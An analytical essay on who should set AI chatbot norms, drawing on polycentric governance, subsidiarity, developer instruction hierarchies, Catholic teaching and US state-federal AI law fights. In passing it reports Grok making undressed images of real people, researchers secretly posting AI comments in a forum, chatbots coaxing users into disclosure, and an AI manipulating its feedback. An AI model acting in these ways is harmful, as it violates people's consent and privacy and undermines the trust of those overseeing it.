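Lieberman's survey shows a mismatch between who South Africans thought should deal with HIV and how the system worked. They overwhelmingly thought it was first of all the national government's job, although the province had the lead on health. Fewer than 20 percent of Eastern Cape residents named donors or civil society as appropriate authorities, although both played a large part. This mismatch is not quite the same as ignorance, because someone can know that the province runs the clinics and still think that the national government should.

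In a 2004 article in the journal *Publius*, Fred Cutler concluded from surveys of Canadian voters that federalism makes it hard for them to hold the right government responsible. For *Blaming Europe?* (2014), Sara Hobolt and James Tilley asked voters across the European Union how responsible their national government and the Union each were for matters such as the economy and health care, and asked experts similar questions. On average, the voters' answers were fairly close to the experts'. However, people who disliked the Union were more likely to blame it when things went badly, and its supporters were more likely to credit it when things went well.

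So shared authority left voters reasonably well informed on average, but it let their loyalties influence whom they held responsible. Hobolt and Tilley found a more serious problem, which was that voters had trouble acting on their judgements when they blamed the Union. A voter who blames her national government can help to remove it at the next election. European Parliament elections don't give a voter who blames the Union a comparable government to remove, so she is more likely to lose trust in the Union as a whole. Better information about who is responsible would do little to help her.

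Outside the state, the power to punish can be weaker still. *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (Black, 2008) examines regimes in which the state shares authority with private bodies or plays no role. Many regulators in these regimes have no legal mandate, and no court, legislative committee or auditor can call them to account. People harmed by their decisions may have had no say in them and have no means of redress.

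One of her examples is the Equator Principles, a set of social and environmental standards that banks apply when they lend for projects such as dams. At the time, no single organization issued, interpreted or revised the principles. The banks applied them to their borrowers and to themselves. A villager who thought a dam broke the principles could complain to the bank, but if the bank interpreted them differently, nobody had the authority to decide who was right. In 2010 the banks formed an association to manage the principles, which filled part of this gap without a government taking over.

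Blame-shifting can happen even when people could find out who was responsible and punish them. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, city, state and federal officials all faced criticism for the deaths and damage in New Orleans. In a survey experiment published in 2008, Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked Americans to rank these officials by how much blame they deserved, and varied what the survey revealed about each one. People who learned the officials' parties blamed the opposing party more, but party mattered less when they also learned what office each official held.

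This suggests that telling users who made a rule would be an easy remedy for some disputes over AI. OpenAI's planned notice that a request violates local law would do this. It would direct users' complaints to the government, which merely changing the subject would not. But a developer that withholds more than the law requires could use the same notice as an excuse, so users would need some way to check whether the law requires the refusal.

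Still, a single authority is not accountable by default. If a monarchy orders a chatbot to leave out criticism of the monarchy, everyone may know who is responsible and still be unable to do anything about it. Dividing authority tends to make it harder to tell who is responsible, but a court or free press outside the monarch's control may be the only thing that can hold the monarch accountable.

Black also separates these problems from what she calls the normative challenge, which comes from competing ideas of the good a regime should pursue. She thinks this challenge is greater in polycentric regimes, though not unique to them. Clear lines of responsibility would not remove it. The religious school could fully explain its rule on contraception, and be willing to lose its licence over it, without bringing the ministry any closer to agreement.

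### Decisions that undo each other

The volunteer's dilemma explains how a gap can persist when every authority waits for another to act. Overlapping authorities can also cause problems when they do act. Agencies, farmers, cities and environmental groups often make a region's water policy in many forums. In a 2018 article in *Environmental Policy and Governance*, Jack Mewhirter, Mark Lubell and Ramiro Berardo used surveys of forum participants and found that decisions in one forum could leave participants worse off in another.

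A post on UC Davis' *Polycentric Governance* (2017) about an earlier conference paper by the same group calls these effects "negative institutional externalities". For example, a flood board might raise a riverbank and ruin a wetland that another committee had just agreed to restore. Both bodies could be well run and clear about their duties, so judging each one separately would miss the harm. An accountability rule that made each body answer only for its own remit would also miss it.

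The survey method is limited because people who lose in one forum may be quick to blame another. International policy offers an example that doesn't rely on impressions. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the ozone regime created a problem for the climate regime. Governments amended the protocol to deal with this, but only after decades.

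Tiffany Morrison and colleagues argued in "The Black Box of Power in Polycentric Environmental Governance" (2019) that research on polycentric systems had paid too little attention to power. They distinguished three kinds: formal authority to write the rules, discretion over how to carry them out, and influence over how everyone understands the problem. An organization chart shows the first kind quite well but may miss the other two. Because the article draws together earlier research on a variety of cases, it establishes that these kinds of power exist and matter, but not how often they decide the outcome.

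Powerful countries can also influence where an issue is argued. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries resisted attempts to address intellectual property in a United Nations trade body. They pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Several centres of authority were formally open to all, but the most powerful countries had the most say over which one counted.

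For AI norms, the developer probably has more of this less visible power than anyone. A government may have the right to ban a chatbot from discussing a topic, but the developer decides how to turn that ban into training data and instructions, and whether it covers a borderline question. Counting the authorities with a formal say would therefore be a poor way to judge who controls the chatbot's answer.

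### Do the benefits depend on conditions?

Defenders can reply that nobody claimed every collection of authorities would produce good results. Carlisle and Gruby, in a 2019 article in the *Policy Studies Journal*, distinguish the features that make a system polycentric from the conditions that help it work well. A polycentric system is more likely to bring the benefits scholars claim, such as adapting to change and reducing risk, if it also meets these enabling conditions. They include generally applicable rules, ways to resolve conflicts, ways to hold the decision-making centres accountable, links across levels for learning and deliberation, and remits that match the boundaries of the problem.

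This explains much of the evidence. American police departments worked under state law and ordinary courts, and their towns held elections. Lieberman criticized polycentric governance that lacked a clear hierarchy or a system for enforcing commitments, so he may disagree with Carlisle and Gruby less than their papers' titles suggest. But if success requires a clear hierarchy, the defenders have conceded much of their case, since a polycentric system is supposed to work without a body that ranks above the others on everything. They can accept a court that settles particular conflicts more easily than a ministry that directs everyone's work.

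The reply is also too easy to defend if nobody can tell whether the conditions hold until the results are in, because a defender could blame any failure on a missing condition and assume after any success that the conditions had been met. A fair test would require recording whether systems meet the conditions before their results are known, then looking for systems that met them and still failed.

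Some conditions can be checked before outcomes are known. South African law provides for district health councils, which bring different parts of the health system together. *Piercing the veil on the functioning and effectiveness of district health system*, a study of Gauteng province, found that only three of its five districts had set one up. Johannesburg and Ekurhuleni, the two large cities, had none, partly because of political tensions. Anyone could have checked this without waiting to see how patients fared, but reading the law alone would have been misleading, because it provided for councils that did not exist.

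A comparison of three countries offers slightly better evidence, because they already differed in how they coordinated donors before the money for HIV arrived. *Comparative health systems research in a context of HIV/AIDS* found that Tanzania and Zambia had long experience of foreign aid and had built measures to coordinate donors. South Africa had received little such aid before then. Its coordination of donors and charities was "somewhat chaotic", and levels of government sometimes came into conflict. This is what Carlisle and Gruby would predict. The paper adds that the arrangements in Tanzania and Zambia did not always work. Three countries are also too few to separate the effect of coordination from that of other differences, such as district size.

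Other conditions are much harder to check in advance. *The Fundamentals*, a guide from the American research centre SESYNC, connects good results with "social fit", the ability to reconcile people's different values, beliefs and expectations. In a dispute over AI norms, that reconciliation is itself the hoped-for result. If the religious school and the ministry could reconcile their values, they would have little need for a theory about which of them should decide.

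The condition about boundaries is also hard to apply to the contraception question, because the parties disagree about whom it affects. A surveyor can find the edge of a river basin, so one can check whether the authorities cover the basin. The condition about conflict resolution is easier to check, since one can ask in advance whether the parties all accept the same court.

The kinds of cases studied add to the doubt about how far these conditions carry over. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, 2023) reports that researchers have often studied water and marine systems, and have extended the work to climate change. People who share a fishery may fight over quotas, but most of them want the fish stock to last. Communities that disagree about what a chatbot should say about homosexuality may have no such common interest on which to base a compromise.

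### AI governance, in theory and so far

Cihon and colleagues were among the first to ask what this history implies for AI. They compared centralized and fragmented international governance. Their examples, mainly from trade, the environment and arms control, support both sides.

A central body can have more influence and save participants the cost of attending dozens of meetings, which poorer countries and charities can least afford. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. But central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs, and a later round with 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership, since strict rules deter countries from joining.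 And if it fails, or if a company captures it, there may be no other body to do its work.

They thought the historical evidence on coordination was ambiguous. A central body makes coordination easier, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate by themselves, as when many trade agreements came together over decades in the World Trade Organization. They advised watching whether the bodies dealing with AI contradicted one another, worked together, and filled gaps before deciding on more centralization. They warned that locking in a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation.

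This argument is careful, but it relies on selected examples, and a critic could choose others. It is also more about problems such as autonomous weapons and cybercrime than about what a chatbot may say. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying problem may be geopolitical, in which case a new central institution would only give countries another place to disagree. The same applies, probably more strongly, to communities whose norms conflict.

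Governments have since created more bodies without putting any one of them in charge. When Cihon and colleagues wrote, countries were negotiating over a Canadian and French proposal for an international panel on AI. The proposed panel became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in 2020, and in 2024 the partnership combined with the AI work of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature that year, and several governments linked their AI safety institutes in an international network. In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments.

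Two of these bodies did join forces, which is a partly encouraging answer to the 2020 question about mergers. But none of the new institutions can tell a developer whether to follow the school's rule or the ministry's. The international gap that existed in 2020 over whose norms a chatbot follows remains, and the bodies that might fill it mostly produce research, principles or obligations for states.

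Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that adding rules could make organizations such as banks and hospitals appear better governed while reducing their control over their AI. In his account, as AI regulation grows, an organization spreads responsibility among legal, compliance, ethics and technical staff, and sets up committees that look impressive but cannot stop a deployment. It relies on outside suppliers for systems it can't fully inspect, and when something goes wrong, people hesitate because nobody is sure who may act.

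The religious school shows why this is plausible. Suppose a new law requires it to keep a risk register, appoint an AI officer and review its tutor every year. The school could do all three and still be unable to change an answer that the foreign developer had built into the model. Parents would hold the school responsible for that answer anyway.

Frimpong offers a hypothesis but no data to test it. He calls his approach conceptual and his six propositions exploratory, although a later passage on policy refers to what "the findings" indicate. He cites his earlier work with a co-author, which found that many AI governance roles are advisory and poorly resourced. That could be because regulation scattered authority, or because organizations had only just begun to create such roles.

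One of the propositions would also be hard to refute. It holds that organizations with a lot of formal governance and little concentrated authority are more likely to experience governance inversion, but formal governance without effective authority is very close to what he means by inversion. His claim about speed is easier to test. Researchers could compare how long similar hospitals take to switch off a faulty AI system before and after a new rule adds a layer of approval at some of them. A longer delay only at the hospitals subject to the rule would support his claim. If the rule also named one person with the power to switch the system off, the delay might shrink.

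## Proposals and interviews that apply the principles to AI and software

Proposals to settle AI norms through subsidiarity or polycentric governance are often less specific about who holds which power than a rule that names one person who can switch off a hospital's AI system. A fair way to judge these proposals is to ask who sets the outer limits, who decides within them, and who prevails when two bodies disagree.

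### The appropriateness framework

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, begin by describing what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. The axiom holds that people who reasoned long enough, with good information and without bias or coercion, would agree on a single ethics. They find it in much thinking about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals. One example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

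They compare the axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which geometers can accept or replace and still have a consistent geometry. They would replace the axiom for AI because some disagreements seem to persist despite education, information and time to think, and because a developer who believes it has found the correct values has a reason to override everyone else's.

The disagreements they cite are between real people, who never reason under ideal conditions, so this evidence can't refute the axiom. But their practical conclusion doesn't depend on refuting it. The religious school and the education ministry might eventually agree about contraception, but the fifteen-year-old girl who asked the AI tutor wants an answer this afternoon, so whoever controls the tutor has to act while people still disagree.

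Leibo and colleagues go further than many pluralists because they don't assume that communities will converge on factual questions either. They regard standards of evidence as norms that also vary between communities. This is a problem for rules like OpenAI's, which allows localization to change the tone of a consumer product but not its facts. The school could ask the tutor to give a failure rate for condoms that its own authorities accept and the ministry's doctors reject. Leibo and colleagues could refuse the request, because they distinguish disputes that better information might resolve from disputes between incompatible values. But they don't explain who would decide which kind of dispute this was.

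Their alternative, the appropriateness framework, judges an AI system by whether it behaves suitably in its setting. It has four design elements:

- contextual grounding, which gives systems information about their setting, such as the region, people's social roles and local holidays;
- community customization, which lets communities shape the norms of the systems they use "while respecting broader societal constraints";
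- continual adaptation, in which systems keep learning from people's approval and disapproval;
- polycentric governance, which spreads decisions over users, app developers, platforms and regulators, "each with defined roles and responsibilities".

### Who sets the constraints and defines the roles?

Leibo and colleagues don't say which society sets the "societal constraints", or through which body. They come closest when they describe how a company might build such a system. One general model could be the template for many specialized ones. The general model's provider would keep "fundamental safety guardrails" in place, and downstream developers would adapt its standards for appropriate behavior.

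That gives the developer a definite power, but its extent depends on what counts as "fundamental". A rule against helping someone make nerve gas surely qualifies. A rule about giving a teenager accurate medical information is harder to classify. The ministry could call it a matter of safety and the school a matter of appropriateness, so whoever classifies it decides the dispute.

The phrase about defined roles has a similar gap. A legislature could define the roles of bodies within one country, and a developer could define its customers' roles by contract. But two bodies with overlapping authority can give opposite orders while each acts within its role. Defining the roles so thoroughly that no two bodies could decide the same question would prevent this, but the centres of authority would then no longer overlap.

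Leibo and colleagues address conflicts at the boundaries between communities, such as a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, or Indigenous communities that want outside developers to negotiate under traditional land tenure. They write that a society must often "manage these kinds of boundary-crossing claims rather than simply rejecting them", and they look to courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise to do this. They add that people may obey a decision they dislike because they accept the procedure, fear force, benefit from the system or are used to it.

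The framework's example of force is the federal enforcement of desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racially segregated public schools. White communities in the American South had strong local norms about who could attend which school, and the federal government overrode them on the grounds that Black children were entitled to equal treatment. The framework presents this as an example of people managing to live together, but it doesn't include a criterion for when a central authority should override a community's norms for the sake of a further value.

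A defender can reply that the paper aims to change the question from how to align AI with human values to how people can live together. That is a reasonable aim for a short paper, but it leaves the hard decisions to courts and legislatures, and a school and a foreign developer may not be subject to the same ones.

The other two design elements could settle disputes without anyone noticing. A tutor that knows the girl's age, her school's religion and the local law can apply a rule more accurately, but it still has to be given the rule. Learning from feedback is riskier. Suppose 300 parents and teachers mark plain answers about contraception as inappropriate, and 40 pupils mark them as helpful. If every response counts equally, the tutor learns not to answer such questions. That amounts to majority rule among the people who responded, although nobody chose to decide the matter that way. Leibo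 and colleagues discuss the danger of a powerful AI system manipulating its feedback, but not how to combine honest feedback that conflicts.

### Civic AI and a policy of one's own

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green, a research director at the University of Oxford, are developing an approach called civic AI. It draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care and on Tang's work on collaboration across differences. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* lists its six principles as attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. An AI system would resemble a local *kami*, a Shinto spirit that watches over one patch of land, and would be part of a "polycentric system".

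These principles describe how an AI system should treat the people around it, but they don't allocate powers. The tutor could be attentive to the girl, her parents and her school and still have three different requests to respond to. Responsiveness to "the community" is useful guidance only after someone has decided which community that is.

The Institute for Ethics in AI presents civic AI as an invitation, not a finished framework, and as a complement to technical safeguards. It cites vTaiwan, a process in which Taiwanese citizens discussed policy online to find points of agreement. A similar process might narrow the tutor dispute. The school might accept an answer that sends the girl to her parents and also gives the clinic's telephone number, and the town council might settle for that. But vTaiwan's participants made recommendations to a government that kept the power to decide, and the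 tutor dispute would still need someone with that power if the discussion failed.

Tang gives a more concrete example of subsidiarity in gpt-oss-safeguard, a moderation model that OpenAI released in October 2025. Tang is involved with ROOST, an organization that builds open tools for online safety and worked with OpenAI on the model. The user supplies a plain-language policy and a piece of content, and the model judges whether the content breaks the policy and gives its reasoning. Tang calls this bringing your own policy, because a community can rewrite its code of conduct whenever its values change and the model will apply the new version.

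Anyone can download the model and run it, so OpenAI can't later replace a forum's decisions with its own. Unlike a customer of a hosted chatbot, a forum that runs its own copy has authority over its moderation in Da Silva's sense, subject to the law.

House rules for a forum are an easy case, though, because they mostly affect people who chose to join. In the tutor dispute, the school could write a policy that flags every answer explaining contraception, and the ministry could write one that flags every failure to explain it. The same model could apply either policy. The model helps a community enforce a norm, but people have to decide whose norm to enforce before they give the model a policy.

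Someone replying to Tang online pressed this point with the extreme case of a community that a persuasive AI has led to embrace cruelty. The commenter asked whether other communities could intervene, cut off its supplies, or only try to persuade it. If they could intervene, the cruel community might claim the same right against them. More ordinary cases include a forum whose policy permits harassing outsiders, or one whose members are children who can't easily leave. Letting every community bring its own policy doesn't establish what it may do to people who never agreed to that policy.

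OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A large platform can afford to make such a classifier, but a small forum usually cannot. On the effectiveness reading of subsidiarity, this difference in ability is an argument for leaving moderation to the platform.

### The developers' own layers

OpenAI and Anthropic have had to write the tie-breaking rule that these proposals leave out, because a model must still respond when it receives contradictory instructions. In its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and the higher-ranked instruction prevails in a conflict. OpenAI's own fundamental rules come first, followed by the other rules it sets for a product, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then instructions from users. OpenAI puts many default behaviours at the bottom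 of the ranking so that a business or a user can change them.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has similar layers. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, the businesses it calls operators adjust Claude's behavior within them, and users can adjust it further within what the operator allows. The constitution also gives users some protections that an operator can't remove. For instance, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

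If the tutor ran on one of these models and the school wrote its instructions, the school would probably prevail over the girl, because both companies let a business restrict what its product will discuss. Under Anthropic's rules, the tutor would at least have to tell her that it couldn't help. The companies' rules give a definite result without the further choice that every definition of subsidiarity required.

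Even this rule requires judgement in borderline cases. Anthropic doesn't want operators to keep users from help they urgently need. If the girl had unprotected sex last night and asks about emergency contraception, which works only if used within a few days, her need is arguably urgent. The school might deny that this kind of urgency counts. Anthropic would in effect settle the question by how it trained the model to interpret the exception.

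The parents, the town council and the ministry have no place of their own in either ranking. They have to act through somebody who does, as when parents complain to the school or the ministry obtains a law that binds the developer. The layers rank the people who give instructions to the product, regardless of who is closest to a question or whom the answer affects.

One could still see subsidiarity here, since the companies leave many choices to lower layers and reserve their firmest limits for severe harms. No school could contain the damage if its chatbot helped someone make a biological weapon, so subsidiarity would set the limit on such help at a higher level on either the necessity or the effectiveness reading.

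But subsidiarity puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to centralize, and here the centre starts with all the power. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reasons for their rules, but no school can make them show that a decision had to be made centrally. Either company can also withdraw an option by revising its document. The town of Hudson likewise held only delegated powers, but it could defend them in court. A school has some leverage because it can enforce its contract or change suppliers, but it has less if the few available suppliers have similar limits.

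The arrangement is therefore central control with delegated options. Particular limits may pass a subsidiarity test, but the structure doesn't come from that principle. Safety and liability give a company that has to answer for its product good reason to keep final control over the worst outcomes, whether or not it accepts subsidiarity.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV has brought the Catholic version of subsidiarity into the discussion of AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed his encyclical on AI on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour and industrial society. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the new encyclical's release.

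In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) lists subsidiarity as a general principle of Catholic social teaching, alongside the common good, the universal destination of goods, solidarity and social justice. The following chapter turns to AI and includes a section on responsibility, transparency and governance. Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* describes him as reaffirming the principles and then applying them to the ethics of AI, work, truth and power.

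Reaffirming subsidiarity does not determine which level should hold a given power over AI. A Catholic school could still cite the principle against the ministry, and parents could cite it against the school. The companion principles don't settle these disputes, because the ministry can argue that the common good requires every pupil to get the same factual account.

An earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), directly linked subsidiarity to AI governance. A commentary on the encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, reports that the earlier document called for distributing regulatory decisions across several levels of society. That rules out giving every decision to one body, but it doesn't specify which level should make which decision. In the tutor dispute, each level thinks the decision is its own.

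### Asking users which level is necessary

In *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?*, Conwill, Levis Scheirer and Scheirer (2026) also tried to apply subsidiarity by asking people who should control the data that everyday software collects. Their version of the principle puts control at the lowest level possible and the highest level necessary. They distinguished three levels, from lowest to highest: the user, the community (such as an employer, a school or a hobby group) and the platform.

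They first monitored network traffic on two identical laptops, one running Windows and one running Ubuntu, a free operating system. They left the operating systems and three browsers idle for an hour each, and 13 applications for ten minutes each. Then they did ordinary things such as sending an email. They classed a product as operating at a higher level of control if it met any of three conditions:

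- it sent a substantial amount of data while idle;
- it contacted organizations they didn't expect;
- its parent company was known for harvesting data.

Only Ubuntu, Proton Mail, DuckDuckGo and Brave Search met none of them. Windows sent about 117,000 bytes to Microsoft during its idle hour. Slack, a workplace chat application, contacted several advertising companies when the researchers used it in Chrome or Firefox.

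This is rough evidence about control. The traffic was encrypted, so Conwill and colleagues couldn't see what the software sent. A user who had chosen to share crash reports could look the same as one who was never asked. Google Search sent no substantial data while idle and contacted nobody unexpected, but the researchers put it at the higher level because Google owns it.

They then interviewed 16 graduate students and employees at their university in the American Midwest, about half of whom had a technical background. The interviewer explained the benefits and drawbacks of sharing data, showed participants the monitoring results and asked them to imagine reasons for control at each level. Participants then chose the level they thought necessary, both for personal use and for use in a group such as a workplace. The table shows how many chose each level.

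| Type of software | Personal use: user / community / platform | Group use: user / community / platform |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 12 / 2 / 2 | 0 / 15 / 1 |
| Browser | 10 / 2 / 4 | 1 / 12 / 3 |
| Email | 13 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 13 / 2 |
| Search engine | 8 / 2 / 6 | 0 / 11 / 5 |
| Social media | 11 / 0 / 5 | 3 / 10 / 3 |
| Chat application | 16 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 13 / 1 |

All 16 participants wanted to control their own data when they chatted privately, but 13 of them thought the community should control it when they chatted as members of a group. They seem fairly clear that an organization may govern what people do as its members but not what they do at home. That supports treating schools and employers as serious candidates for authority over AI norms, alongside users and developers.

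All 16 participants cited privacy as a reason for user control, and 15 cited keeping behaviour in line with the group's goals as a reason for community control. Some also argued from shared values, consent and fair treatment at work. One woman was content for the university to control her data because, she said, "I agree with its values so strongly". Another participant thought that signing an employment agreement gave an employer more right to someone's data than using Google Search gave Google. A third worried about employers who monitor workers by the minute to extract more labour.

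The same tension also led people to opposite answers. Some would have preferred user control but chose the platform because they thought free services couldn't survive without the data. Others saw the appeal of platform control but chose the user because they didn't trust large technology companies to behave well without stronger regulation. Both groups knew that people give up privacy for convenience, but they disagreed about whether this was worthwhile, whom to trust, and what "necessary" meant.

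Conwill and colleagues count software as abiding by subsidiarity if it operates at the level their interviewees considered necessary. On that definition, the principle can't be used to show that the interviewees are wrong. If all 16 had considered it necessary for Slack to share their messages with advertisers, Slack would have counted as abiding by subsidiarity. This is an example of Da Silva's redundancy charge, since a reader who knows what the interviewees considered necessary learns nothing more from being told that the software abides by subsidiarity.

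The verdicts also depend on how Conwill and colleagues treat minority preferences. None of the browsers or social media services they tested operated at the lower level. Most participants wanted user control of both, and a few wanted platform control. The researchers concluded that subsidiarity was achievable in browsers for the minority who wanted platform control, but that it was not achieved in social media. They also described user control as the majority choice for search engines, although only half (8 of 16) chose it.

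Their strongest criticism is of chat applications, where everyone wanted user control for personal use and neither product they tested, Slack or Discord, offered it. They acknowledge that Signal or Telegram might have done better. They also note that everyone they interviewed had at least a bachelor's degree, and that people in marginalized groups, who suffer more from privacy violations, might draw the line elsewhere.

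Conwill and colleagues observe that people may tell a chatbot more than they would tell other software because it talks like a sympathetic person. They ask whether the user is really in control if the interface coaxes her into disclosing things. Their study concerns data, not what an AI system may say, but the same doubt applies to a user who sets her own AI norms through a conversation that the developer has designed.

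### How theologians and engineers read the principle

People who know subsidiarity well might apply it more consistently than people who are new to it. In *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (2025, revised 2026), Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues compared eight theologians with eight software engineers. The theologians had doctorates and specialized in Catholic social teaching. The engineers had little or no familiarity with that teaching and no strong religious affiliation.

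Each participant received descriptions of seven designs for social media and five for chatbots, along with a handout that explained six Catholic principles, including subsidiarity. For each principle, the interviewer asked participants which designs they would choose if they were building a system to follow it, and why. They could choose any number, including none. The table shows how many participants chose each chatbot design for subsidiarity.

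| Chatbot design | Engineers (of 8) | Theologians (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| People can adjust the model's parameters | 6 | 6 |
| The company trains the model to respect human rights | 2 | 5 |
| The model works equally well across languages | 0 | 4 |
| The chatbot doesn't pretend to be human | 1 | 3 |
| The model uses no more context than it needs | 1 | 1 |

The two groups agreed on adjustable parameters, which fits the familiar idea of subsidiarity as local choice. More of the theologians also saw subsidiarity in designs that depend on the company. One of them said, "I don't see subsidiarity simply as a value of decentralization", and argued that some ethical values have to hold for the whole system. Four theologians and one engineer gave similar reasons for their chatbot choices. With groups this small, none of the differences for subsidiarity was statistically significant at the usual 5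 percent level.

The theologians' reading is faithful to the Catholic tradition, which has always given the higher body duties as well as limits. On that reading, knowing more about the principle didn't narrow down the answer. Six of the eight theologians chose adjustable parameters and five chose training by the company, so at least three must have chosen both. Agreement was also easier because the designs were created in earlier research to embody Catholic social teaching.

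The researchers also interviewed a historian of Catholic social teaching, whom they had mistaken for a theologian. She understood the principles much as the theologians did, but for almost every principle, she thought none of the designs embodied it. She explained that historians try to keep to a text's original meaning, while theologians treat it as a set of living ideas and are more willing to see a principle in a new setting. Conwill and colleagues conclude that a person's profession affects how they turn a value into a design. One historian is very thin evidence, but her answers show that two experts can share an understanding of subsidiarity and still disagree about whether a piece of software follows it.

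Nobody in the study had to choose between conflicting designs. Adjustable parameters and training on human rights are compatible as long as the adjustments respect those rights. But the religious school would use its parameters to stop the tutor from explaining contraception, while the company might have trained the model to treat accurate health information as a right. One theologian said that the people most affected by an issue should guide the decision, but the school and the girl could each claim to be the most affected.

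## Three disputes over AI behaviour, examined authority by authority

The theologians and engineers could endorse several designs at once, but governments, regulators and forum moderators have faced incompatible demands. Three recent disputes are documented well enough to show who claimed authority over an AI system's behaviour and who managed to use it. In the United States, the federal government and the states are fighting over which of them may regulate AI. Regulators in several countries intervened when the chatbot Grok edited photographs of real people to make them appear undressed. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in an online forum that prohibited such comments.

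### American state AI laws

Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 to regulate software that helps decide who gets a job, a school place or medical care. As National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains, developers of such "high-risk" systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this as unlawful differences in treatment or impact that disfavor people because of race, age, disability or other protected characteristics. Employers and other organizations that used the systems had to assess the systems' impact every year. The act exempted the use of AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

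Colorado's claim to authority came from the applicants, who live in the state and elect its legislature. Congress also had a claim, because developers sell the same models in every state. xAI, Elon Musk's company, wanted to decide for itself what its model, Grok, says. People in other states also had an interest, because a model retrained to satisfy Colorado might answer them differently, but they had no vote there.

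President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge such laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order could not itself repeal state laws, because preemption, in which the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law, generally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized. Senators had earlier voted 99 to 1 against a broad AI preemption proposal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

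On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act on a framework that would divide power over AI between the federal government and the states. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), states could not regulate how companies develop AI, or penalize a developer when someone else used its product unlawfully. They could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, decide where data centers go and choose AI tools for their own police and schools.

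xAI sued Colorado on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later. xAI argued that the act violated its freedom of speech and regulated conduct far outside the state. The Justice Department made an equal protection argument, which CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* summarizes: the act made companies guard against unintended discrimination while permitting some discrimination to promote diversity. Only xAI's complaint about conduct outside Colorado concerns which level of government may act. The free speech and equal protection arguments, if correct, would also stop Congress from passing the same law.

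No court had ruled on these claims when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May. The new law relies on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but Polis had urged legislators to amend the original act when he signed it in 2024, and they had postponed it once, so Colorado might have scaled it back without federal pressure.

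The federal campaign continued after Colorado repealed the law that was its main target. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted to seek comments on a statement that federal law overrides statutes like Colorado's where the two conflict. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, notes that the proposal singled out the repealed law.

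In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI systems, but not how people use them. Their later, narrower FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. By December 2026, Congress had not enacted a law displacing state AI laws. Democrats had won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought states might move faster than Congress.

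#### Closeness and spillovers

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, defended state AI laws at a public debate on 1 December. He said that states had acted because Congress had not, and that they were "laboratories of democracy" that could try different approaches for Congress to build on. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument and the replies.

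The evidence that states serve as laboratories is mixed. They do borrow and extend one another's ideas. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reports that Illinois legislators took parts of the safety laws that California and New York had passed and added a requirement for independent audits. But copying a law doesn't show whether it works. Colorado replaced its original act nearly seven weeks before it was due to take effect, so nobody learned whether it would have reduced discrimination.

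Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, answered Fiefia by describing the burden of differing rules. Companies that operate nationwide could face several definitions of an AI product, and some laws already require them to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. In the Colorado case, xAI said compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model". If xAI had to retrain the single model that all its users share, Colorado's legislators would also change the answers people get in Texas.

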